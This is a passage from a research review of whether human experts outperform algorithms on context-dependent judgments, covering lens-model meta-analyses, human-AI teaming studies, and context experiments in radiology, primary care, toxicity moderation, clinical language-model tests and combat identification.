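The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the reasons for a person's errors. Take a doctor who estimates how ill each patient is from temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Researchers call these facts cues. An analyst uses them to fit two linear formulas, one that predicts what happened to the patients and one that predicts the doctor's estimates. The accuracy of the doctor's estimates is then

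r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²) × (1 − R_s²))

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these quantities from 78 papers, which covered 259 task environments (particular tasks under particular conditions) and almost 320,000 individual judgments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes | 0.55 |
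| R_e | Predictability: how well a linear formula using the cues predicts the outcomes | 0.79 |
| R_s | Consistency: how well a linear formula using the cues predicts the person's judgments | 0.80 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.81 |
| C | The correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the formulas leave unexplained | 0.05 |

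The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.

Accurate contextual judgment would increase C. If a doctor notices that a patient has turned grey and raises the risk estimate, and the patient then gets worse, the judgment and the outcome both depart from the formulas in the same direction. But C also rises when the doctor uses the recorded cues in a way that a linear formula can't express, such as treating a very low temperature as being as alarming as a very high one. A modern classifier can learn such patterns, so only part of C reflects side information.

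The average C of 0.05 may understate how much insight experts have. Many experimenters generated the outcomes from a formula, so there was nothing outside the formula for people to notice. Karelaia and Hogarth also assumed a C of zero where experimental papers did not report it. C was 0.13 where people had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. It was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

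With the experts' average values (G of 0.68, R_e of 0.74 and R_s of 0.83), even a C of 0.17 adds only about 0.06 to their accuracy, while their inconsistency lowers it by about 0.09. Replacing the experts with a linear formula fitted to their own past judgments, a technique called bootstrapping, would lose the insight reflected in C but remove the inconsistency, for a small net gain in accuracy. C would have to be about 0.23 for the experts to match the formula.

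Across all 259 environments, bootstrapping had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people whose judgments the formulas imitated. The bootstrapping figure is an estimate, because Karelaia and Hogarth could not test the formulas on new cases.

### Which features made people more accurate

Karelaia and Hogarth then compared the environments by type. The table gives the average accuracy of people's judgments (r_a) in each group.

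| Feature of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of cues | Two: 0.63. Three: 0.55. More than three: 0.51 |
| Source of the cues, in tasks with more than three | Supplied by the experimenter: 0.46. Worked out by the person: 0.62 |
| Redundancy, or how far the cues overlap | None: 0.61. Some: 0.53. High: 0.54 |
| Importance of the cues | All equal: 0.66. Unequal, but weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one: 0.57. Each cue outweighs all the weaker ones together: 0.51 |
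| Practice over several rounds of cases | No: 0.44. Yes: 0.60 |

People were less accurate with more cues, mainly because the weights they gave the cues matched the right ones less well. G, which measures this match, averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more. A classifier can weight many cues well if it has enough data, so a long list of recorded facts is a reason to expect it to do better than people.

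A more encouraging result for contextual judgment is that people who had to examine a case and decide what was relevant did better than people who received a table of numbers, although they were less consistent. The number of environments is small (27 against 67), and the two kinds of study differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people are better at noticing relevant cues than at combining them.

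Redundancy among cues affects how much people gain from practice. Cues are redundant when they overlap, as pulse and temperature do in many infections, so that one can substitute for another. Karelaia and Hogarth multiplied G by R_s to measure how well people handled a task apart from its predictability. In highly redundant environments, the result was 0.46 where people had no chance to practise and 0.83 where they did. In environments without redundancy, practice made no difference. Most laboratory studies had no redundancy, whereas every field study whose redundancy they could classify had at least some. Laboratory results may therefore understate what people can learn on the job.

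More predictable tasks allow more accurate judgment because R_e multiplies the rest of the equation's main term. But people did not match the right weights any better in predictable environments than in noisy ones. They were also no more consistent, except in field studies, where predictability and consistency correlated at 0.52.

In 163 environments with data from before and after practice, people's accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. The type of feedback also mattered. Explaining how the task worked, for example which cues mattered most, improved people's use of the cues, but giving them only the correct answer after each case had no detectable benefit. In a noisy task, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

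These results concern how accurate people are, but a human advantage depends on how accurate they are compared with an algorithm. The closest comparison in the lens-model data is between people and their own bootstrapping formulas. The gap in accuracy was smaller when people had to find the cues themselves, when cues overlapped, when the judges were experienced, when they had a chance to learn, and when the environment was less predictable. But the formulas were still more accurate, on average, in every category that Karelaia and Hogarth examined.

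Even the list of features is uncertain. Karelaia and Hogarth treated their significance tests as rough guides because the environments studied were not a random sample of any wider population. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) warns that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, so their conclusions about which features matter may be wrong.

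### When experts deserve trust

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau noted that researchers kept finding good judgment in some occupations, including weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor judgment in others, including clinical psychologists, parole officers and people who select staff. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau argued that the tasks explained the difference.

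| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they are judging stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they are judging objects | they are judging human behaviour |
| outcomes are fairly predictable | outcomes are hard to predict |
| the same task comes up repeatedly | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is missing |
| they can break the problem into parts | they have to judge it as a whole |

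In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment must contain stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next, and people must be able to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Outcomes can still be uncertain. Poker players, for example, can become skilled because the odds are stable, even though they lose many hands. They added that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold.

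Both accounts predict when an expert will be good, but they are much weaker at predicting when an expert will outperform a classifier, because most of the same conditions help the classifier. A repetitive task with predictable outcomes and quick feedback also produces thousands of labelled examples to train on. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better where outcomes are nearly random, because algorithms can pick up weak regularities and apply them consistently. They also expect algorithms to do better where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses.

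Kahneman and Klein also gave conditions for building a good algorithm. The builders need confidence that they have the right variables, an outcome they can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A human advantage is most plausible where the conditions for expertise hold but some of these do not. In one of their examples, nurses in a unit for newborn babies could recognise dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses had seen many babies and soon learned which ones were ill, so both conditions for expertise held. But some of the signs they used were not in the medical literature, so nobody building a risk score would have known to include them. Interviewers got the nurses to describe these signs, which could then be added to a formula, so this kind of advantage may not last.

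Air defence crews get little practice at their most important decision, because a crew may go through a whole war without encountering a friendly aircraft that looks hostile on the radar. Simulators can teach only the patterns their designers thought of. Content reviewers get plenty of practice, but their feedback comes mostly from other reviewers, so they can learn to agree with their colleagues without learning what a post meant to the people who read it.

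### What happens when people use AI advice

The largest recent meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is about people working with AI systems. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results on the same task for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis uses 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. This allows comparison between experiments that score performance in different ways.

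On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended on which was stronger:

| | Person with AI compared with person alone | Person with AI compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| AI better than person | 0.74 | −0.54 |

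The two figures in the top row are the same because the person outperforms the AI there. AI advice therefore helped people in both groups. Where the AI was weaker, any improvement on the person's own performance counted as complementarity. Where the AI was stronger, people had to follow it nearly all the time just to match it, but they didn't follow it that often. The same happened in the four clinical studies without a gain that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

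Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The gain of 0.46 gives this some support, since people benefit from a weaker adviser only if they take its good advice and ignore much of the bad. The paper illustrates the point with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each.

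| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The room for improvement was probably similar in the two tasks. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, only the AI would be right on about 14% of the bird images, and only the person on about 15% of the reviews. Participants gained 9 of the possible 14 points on the birds but ended up 4 points below the AI on the reviews. Most of the reviews that only the person got right were probably lucky guesses, since 55% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance.

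The bird result depends on the accuracy of the AI, which was the same in every task. A more accurate AI would have moved the bird task into the group where the AI is stronger, so the result does not show that people have an advantage at identifying birds. The same problem limits the whole meta-analysis as a guide to deployment. An evaluator can't tell from a description of the task whether a person alone outperforms the AI alone, and has to test both on the cases in question. The answer can also change quickly, and because the experiments end in June 2023, a task on which people were ahead then may now be one where the AI is stronger.

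Some of the task features that Vaccaro and colleagues coded are known in advance. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, had better results than tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = 0.19 against −0.27). Classification tasks are all of the second kind, so this difference can't help anyone choose between them. Explanations of the AI's answer, statements of its confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference. Results did differ by type of data, such as images and numbers, but an evaluator can't use that difference to decide which photographs to send to a person. The results also varied widely. Of that variation, 97.7% came from something other than sampling error, and the coded features left much of that unexplained.

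### Whether people had a chance to learn

The main update since then concerns feedback, one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave participants a single session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with outcome feedback.

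People with AI help did slightly better than the better of either people or AI alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when they got none (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference is weak, because the data were only an estimated 2.36 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not.

The pattern was stronger in studies that also showed participants an explanation of the AI's answer. With feedback, g was 0.30, and without it, −0.31. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check whether the AI was right. This is plausible because an explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing. But the estimate for feedback and explanations together is based on only 24 effect sizes and has a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.48. No study assigned feedback to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in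 other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn.

This differs from the lens-model finding that outcome feedback did not help, perhaps because people were learning different things. In the lens-model studies, they had to work out from noisy outcomes how much weight each cue deserved. A person with an AI adviser mainly has to learn when the adviser tends to be wrong, which may be easier. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with data on each case and found that participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals, but not otherwise.

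If feedback does matter, its benefit would be hardest to get in tasks where mistakes do the most harm. An emergency doctor, for example, may never learn what happened to a patient after admission. An evaluation that gives participants the right answer after every case may therefore overstate how well people will work with a classifier in the field.

### What an average leaves out

A referee of the paper by Vaccaro and colleagues objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that organisations keep people in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, severe errors, which average performance does not capture. In the final paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if they prevent such errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average, and recommend measures that account for the consequences of each kind of error.

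The experiments were too short to settle the matter. If 1% of cases are broken-leg cases, a participant who judges 30 cases has a 74% chance of seeing none. Pooling many participants doesn't help if they all judge the same 30 cases. Experimenters who want to study rare cases have to include them deliberately, then weight the results by how often such cases occur in practice.

Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people excel at subtasks involving "contextual understanding and emotional intelligence". That may well be true, but the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues could not test it, because none of the eleven features they coded for each experiment recorded whether the person had information that the AI lacked. In the typical experiment, the participant looked at the same image, text or table of numbers as the AI, so even a perceptive participant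 could not notice an unusual, decisive fact that the experimenter had left out of the materials.

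## Experiments that give or withhold context

To measure how much context matters, an experimenter can keep a case the same and change only what the judge knows about its situation. The typical experiment in the meta-analyses gave the person and the AI the same materials throughout, so it did not measure this. Researchers have run experiments that vary context in medicine and content moderation, and some related ones on combat identification.

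A person or a classifier can misjudge a context-dependent case because the context is missing (they never received the decisive fact) or unused (they received it but ignored or misread it). Adding input can fix only missing context. To tell which problem a classifier has, an evaluator can add the fact to its input and run the case again. If the answer becomes right, the context was missing. If it stays wrong, the classifier needs different training, or the case needs a different judge.

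### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely explanation, and if not, cancer becomes more likely. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues use this example in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to explain why radiologists read the patient's history as well as the X-ray.

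In one experiment, 227 radiologists judged X-rays of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's history added, with an AI system's predictions added, and with both added. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, an image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and never received patient histories. Five specialists in chest radiology, who saw both the X-ray and the history, supplied the reference labels.

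Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once, but a group of 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget the earlier sessions. The gap seems to have worked, since their answers moved towards the AI's prediction only in sessions where they could see it.

Seeing the history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the reference labels. The average distance was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this was a reduction of only about 0.01. Even this may slightly overstate the improvement, because the five specialists had read the same notes. A misleading note could have misled the radiologist and the specialists in the same way, which would have improved the radiologist's score.

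The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although CheXpert on its own was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' answers moved 18.3% closer to the predictions. With the predictions, they did better when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although their own opinions and the predictions were based on the same X-ray, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most patients would be better off with CheXpert alone or a radiologist alone than with a radiologist who sees CheXpert's prediction.

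CheXpert lacks the context of patient history, which engineers could in principle supply. The main obstacle is privacy law, since somebody has to check clinical notes by hand for identifying details before anyone can train on them. The radiologists, by contrast, received the AI predictions but combined them badly with their other information.

Some radiologists used the predictions better than others. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings, counting any probability above 50% as a yes. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI, by about 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation in how well the two matched. The association was not statistically significant in several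 alternative analyses, so it is a weak basis for choosing who should work with a classifier.

### How often doctors miss context

The radiologists received the history ready to read, but in an ordinary consultation the doctor has to notice a clue, ask about it and change the plan. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses the term contextual error for an inappropriate plan that results from ignoring the patient's circumstances. For example, a patient's diabetes may be out of control because the patient cannot afford insulin. A doctor who doesn't ask may prescribe a higher dose, and the record will show a sensible response to a high blood sugar reading. Someone who has only the record can rarely detect the mistake, and a classifier trained on such records would learn to repeat it.

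Researchers can observe these errors by sending actors to doctors as undercover patients. Between April 2007 and April 2009, actors visited 111 internists. At each visit the actor presented a variant of one of four stories, with one hint of a medical complication and one hint of a difficulty in the patient's life, such as problems with transport or money. In some visits the patient in the story had neither problem, but the doctor could find that out only by asking. The doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life.

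| What was behind the hints | Visits that ended in an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A difficulty in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

These are not error rates for ordinary practice, because the actors gave the doctor an opportunity to make a mistake in every visit. No classifier was tested on the same patients, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors do better than classifiers. It shows how much of a possible advantage doctors can lose by not asking. If a rule always prescribed the standard treatment, it could at best be right in every visit where the hints led to nothing relevant, and it would be wrong in every visit where the patient's circumstances should change the treatment. Doctors were right in 73% and 22% of these visits, respectively, so such a rule would make fewer errors than they did unless circumstances mattered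 in more than 55% of visits. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, put the real figure at about 40% to 50%. No real classifier would be perfect on the simple visits, and one that failed on all the others would have to be close to perfect on them to match the doctors.

Doctors do better with real patients. In the 2020 study, patients carried audio recorders into 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians at six medical centres for US veterans. Trained listeners found 6,860 clues to difficulties in the patients' lives, and the clinicians asked about 55% of these clues. Before receiving feedback, the clinicians addressed 67% of the difficulties that came to light, and afterwards they addressed 72%.

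These figures leave out difficulties that nobody mentioned. When the clinicians asked about a clue, they found a relevant difficulty 57% of the time. If the clues they passed over pointed to difficulties just as often, the clinicians would have addressed only about 54% of all the difficulties, with or without feedback. The true figure is probably higher, because clinicians are likely to ask about the more promising clues.

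The recordings also suggest that using context helps patients. Four to six months later, the problem behind the clue had improved in 73% of cases where the plan took account of the patient's life and in 46% of cases where it did not. But clinicians may have addressed the easier problems more often.

Feedback improved only some kinds of attention. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent actors on 217 visits to 59 primary care providers in New Jersey. The providers did 46% of what guidelines expected before feedback and 56% afterwards, with the clearest gains in smoking advice and depression screening. But the share of visits in which they found out why a patient was not taking diabetes medicine barely changed, from 59% to 60%. They also documented tasks they had not performed, at a rate of 18% before feedback and 16%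 afterwards. A classifier that reads the notes therefore receives some false context.

The 2022 paper reports a randomized trial of whether software can help by showing clinicians the clues. Before the visit, patients answered seven questions about their difficulties. A program also searched their records for signs such as missed appointments and repeated emergency visits. In 177 visits, the clinician saw the results in a box at the start of the visit note, sometimes with further alerts. In 275 other visits, the clinician saw neither.

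| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Clues that the clinician asked about | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Difficulties that the care plan addressed | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Problems that improved within about six months | 48.5% | 42.6% |

The display supplied missing context, but the clinicians still left more than 40% of the difficulties out of their plans. Some of these came up only during the conversation, so the display could not have included them. Others were on the screen but had no effect on the plans.

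After statistical adjustment, the trial found no difference in patients' outcomes, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the recorded visits, plans that took account of the patient's life had a success rate 27 percentage points higher than other plans. Even if the plans caused all of that difference, a display that makes such plans 7.6 percentage points more common would raise the overall success rate by only about 2 points.

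Doctors can also fail to use evidence against a classifier. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, since 70% of the patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome straight away.

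The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. They may have missed the error because they followed the label and left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had almost no comparison that could show the label was wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not notice that either.

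### Comments with and without the conversation

Most systems for detecting abusive comments classify each comment without the message it replies to, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). But a reply such as "Great argument!" reads as praise on its own and as sarcasm if the previous comment was an insult. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often this matters. They took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and had two groups of paid raters judge whether each was toxic. A toxic comment was one rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title.

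| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic without context** | 7 | 4 |
| **Not toxic without context** | 9 | 230 |

Context changed 13 of the 250 verdicts, or 5.2%. Because toxic comments are rare, these few changes had a large effect on which comments were judged toxic. The raters without context flagged 11 comments, including only 7 of the 16 that the raters with context considered toxic. The other 4 were false positives by the same standard. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss these errors, because the raters without context were right 94.8% of the time.

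Some of the 13 changes may have nothing to do with context, because two groups of three raters will disagree about some comments even when they see the same thing. A second group that also judged the comments without context would have shown how often this happens.

In early tests, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that raters given more of the conversation tended to ignore it completely. The final experiment therefore showed raters only the previous comment as context and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the comment they were judging.

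Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether context helps classifiers, using 20,000 other comments labeled by raters who had seen the context. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a toxic comment above a non-toxic one. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored 79.3% when it received only the comment and 81.9% when it also received the previous one. That difference was not statistically significant, and classifiers built to read the previous comment showed no consistent gain. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because only 1.5% of the comments were toxic in context. Each test set of 2,000 comments contained about 30 toxic ones, and context would have mattered for only some of those.

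Context can make comments look better or worse. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), it mostly changed judgments from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding conversation was usually neutral or friendly. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether a classifier without context misses abuse or flags too much on the platform's own conversations.

Current language models can read the previous comment or the whole thread, so missing context is no longer a technical problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested whether models use that context, with 1.25 million news-site comments that crowd raters had already labelled. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the comments without context, it often mistook the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four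 or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged a comment that recommended an "awesome article" to "you", but not the same comment with "they" instead.

Replies deep in a thread contain "you" more often, because people are answering each other. Haiku's mistakes therefore made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, whereas it fell by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels.

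Haiku's error grew when it received the previous comment, which should have helped by showing whom "you" refers to and what the reply is about. Among replies, the gap between its trend and the raters' rose from 1.29 points per level to 1.59. The gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, hardly changed, and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, had almost no gap until it received the previous comment.

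This comparison could have been unfair to the models because the original raters had not seen the previous comment, so Yue and Vance also used labels from raters who had. Toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level in those raters' labels but rose by 1.92 in Haiku's. Here the context was unused or misread, and supplying more of it did not help.

Pronouns cause part of the error. When Haiku was not given the previous comment, replacing "you" with words such as "they" removed about two thirds of its error. When it was given the previous comment, replacing the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of the error among replies in which either comment addressed someone. Something else about two people answering each other seems to make the model more likely to classify a reply as toxic. An engineer who knew only that the model misjudged replies would probably have added the rest of the conversation,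 which might have increased the error.

### Identification aids in combat

Some of the best-known experiments on combat identification varied what people knew about the machine but kept the target's context the same. In *Trust in and Reliance on Automated Combat Identification Aids* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied an "identification friend or foe" system for foot soldiers. It reports "friend" if the other soldier's transponder replies and "unknown" otherwise. "Unknown" could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

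The chance that a soldier reported as "unknown" is an enemy depends on how often friendly transponders fail. Suppose 40 friendly and 40 enemy soldiers are in an area. If 10 of the friendly transponders are broken, the device reports "unknown" for 50 soldiers, of whom 80% are enemies. If 20 are broken, it reports "unknown" for 60, of whom 67% are enemies. The same reading therefore calls for more caution in the second situation, but a soldier can't tell from the reading alone which situation applies.

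In the experiment, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at simulated figures, with and without the device. The device's reliability varied, and half of the participants were told how reliable it was. They matched their willingness to shoot to its reliability better than participants who had to work it out for themselves. The result supports giving people this information, but the experiment was small and took place in a simulator.

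Telling people more about the machine can also do harm. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the experimenters had explained why errors might occur. The explanation restored their trust even when the aid was unreliable. An evaluator should therefore test whether an explanation helps people distinguish the aid's right answers from its wrong ones.

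The most frequently quoted figures for image recognition come from Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall to 30% or less in snow.

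These numbers are weak evidence of a human advantage. Readers can't tell how many images they cover, how hard those images were, or how often the soldiers or the classifier mistook something else for a tank. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, and there is no figure for the soldiers in snow. The comparison is nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved since. If the drop in snow was real, distribution shift probably caused it, because the tank was still in the picture and the classifier had presumably learned from few snowy scenes. The obvious remedy would be to train on more snowy scenes, and sending the system more pictures of the same tank might do little.

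None of these experiments measured how much a crew gains from knowing, for example, that a friendly patrol is due back along a certain road. Measuring that would require showing two groups the same targets and giving only one the patrol schedule.

### Language models in simulated consultations

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment article in Nature Medicine, lists recent comparisons of doctors and language models. In two 2026 studies, by Saab and colleagues and by Liévin and colleagues, actors playing patients consulted either a primary care doctor or an AI system by text chat. Brodeur and colleagues compared second opinions on real emergency cases, using only text. Ferber and colleagues had an AI system work through emergency cases in a simulated hospital record, where it had to choose which tests to order.

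| Comparison | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues, 19 doctors | Right diagnosis among the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues, 21 doctors | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 76 cases | Exact or nearly exact diagnosis at triage | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Ferber and colleagues, 311 cases | Right diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |
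| Ferber and colleagues, 311 cases | Relevant procedures requested | 38.3% | 53.5% |

The AI did better in every comparison, and the models were older than those in use at the end of 2026, so the lead is probably larger now. But the experiments withheld much of the context that doctors normally use, so the results support a narrower claim than "AI is better than doctors". In a text chat, a doctor can't examine the patient or see that they are pale or short of breath, and these doctors weren't used to consulting this way. Given the same text, the doctors made worse use of it than the AI did, but the experiments don't show how much an examination would have helped them.

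The last row of the table shows that the AI in the experiment by Ferber and colleagues was better at requesting relevant procedures. This matters for missing context because a common defence of human judgment is that people can go and find the decisive fact. However, the patients' side of the conversation came from hospital summaries, so the patients could only reveal what a doctor had thought worth writing down. A patient who can't afford insulin, for example, might never have mentioned it.

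### Altered questions and incomplete information

Other tests change the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises several of these from a review of clinical AI by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. In one, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The medical facts stayed the same, but the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third.

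Missing context cannot explain this drop, because the models still had all the information they had before. They may have partly relied on recognising familiar answers. Alternatively, the altered questions may be harder for anyone, since a person has to be sure that every other option is wrong. To find out whether humans have an advantage here, an evaluator would have to give doctors the same altered questions and compare their drop with the models'.

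Johri and colleagues (2025) made the task more like a consultation, in which models had to ask follow-up questions, cope with incomplete information or revise their decisions as new details emerged. Performance fell again, partly because the models did not ask for facts that were available. A longer input would fix this only if someone else already knew which facts to include. The doctors who didn't ask the actors about their hints failed in the same way.

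A test by McCoy and colleagues (2025) directly measures whether a model uses the context it receives. In each of its 750 questions, the test-taker reads about a patient, learns a new fact and judges how much more or less likely a diagnosis or treatment has become. Experienced doctors did better than the models, which performed more like medical students and tended to commit strongly to an answer even when the case was ambiguous. The correct answers come from panels of experts, so the scoring favours people who reason as the panel does. The test is still a good way to detect unused context, because the decisive fact is in the question.

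All three sets of results come from 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. An evaluator should reuse the methods but not assume that the scores still apply. The methods are also only a first step, because few tests use the information that doctors work with. Another review that Handler describes covered more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data.

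### Contextual errors in AI systems

In *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025), Li, Reis and colleagues apply the term "contextual error" to AI outputs that seem appropriate given the medical record but are flawed because of "missing or misunderstood context". They argue that one common cause is distribution shift between hospitals, regions or populations. Another is that models learn from medical literature, exam questions and narrow tasks that leave out the complexity of real care.

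As a remedy, they propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to a new specialty, population or set of available data without further training. For example, a system that normally classifies a tumour from images of tissue would rely on laboratory results and notes if the images were unavailable. The published version, *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026), makes the same proposal. Both papers describe a vision for future systems, and neither shows that such a system makes fewer contextual errors than current ones.

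Context switching could help when a model misinterprets context, for example by applying a large hospital's practices to a rural clinic. It can do little about a fact that nobody has collected. If a patient has told no one that insulin is too expensive, a model that interprets the record correctly will still recommend a higher dose.

Asking patients about their circumstances takes staff time. In the 2022 trial by Weiner and colleagues, a seven-item questionnaire revealed many such difficulties, but patients needed a research assistant's help with 431 of the 452 completed questionnaires. A hospital that wants its classifier to match a doctor who asks good questions may have to pay staff to question patients.

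## Investigations of combat identification errors

Unlike the experiments on identification aids, official inquiries into real mistakes record what people knew about the target. Investigators have recordings, logs and testimony, and can sometimes trace a fact from the person who had it to the point where it was lost. The public record on five sets of incidents between 1983 and 2024 is detailed enough to ask the same four questions about each: what the machine indicated, what contextual facts existed, who had them, and whether using them would have changed the decision.

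### How crews identify an aircraft

A crew usually starts by sending an "identification friend or foe" query, and the aircraft's transponder replies in one of several modes. When the US Navy patrolled the Persian Gulf in the 1980s, Modes I, II and IV were for military aircraft, while any aircraft, including airliners, could reply in Mode III. A friendly aircraft's transponder may not reply because it is broken or accidentally switched off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

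An aircraft's height, speed and course give more clues, but military and civilian flight profiles overlap. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that, in the Gulf, Iran's F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and an Airbus airliner climbed at 350 to 370. A crew can also listen for an aircraft's own radar, but a fighter pilot can switch it off.

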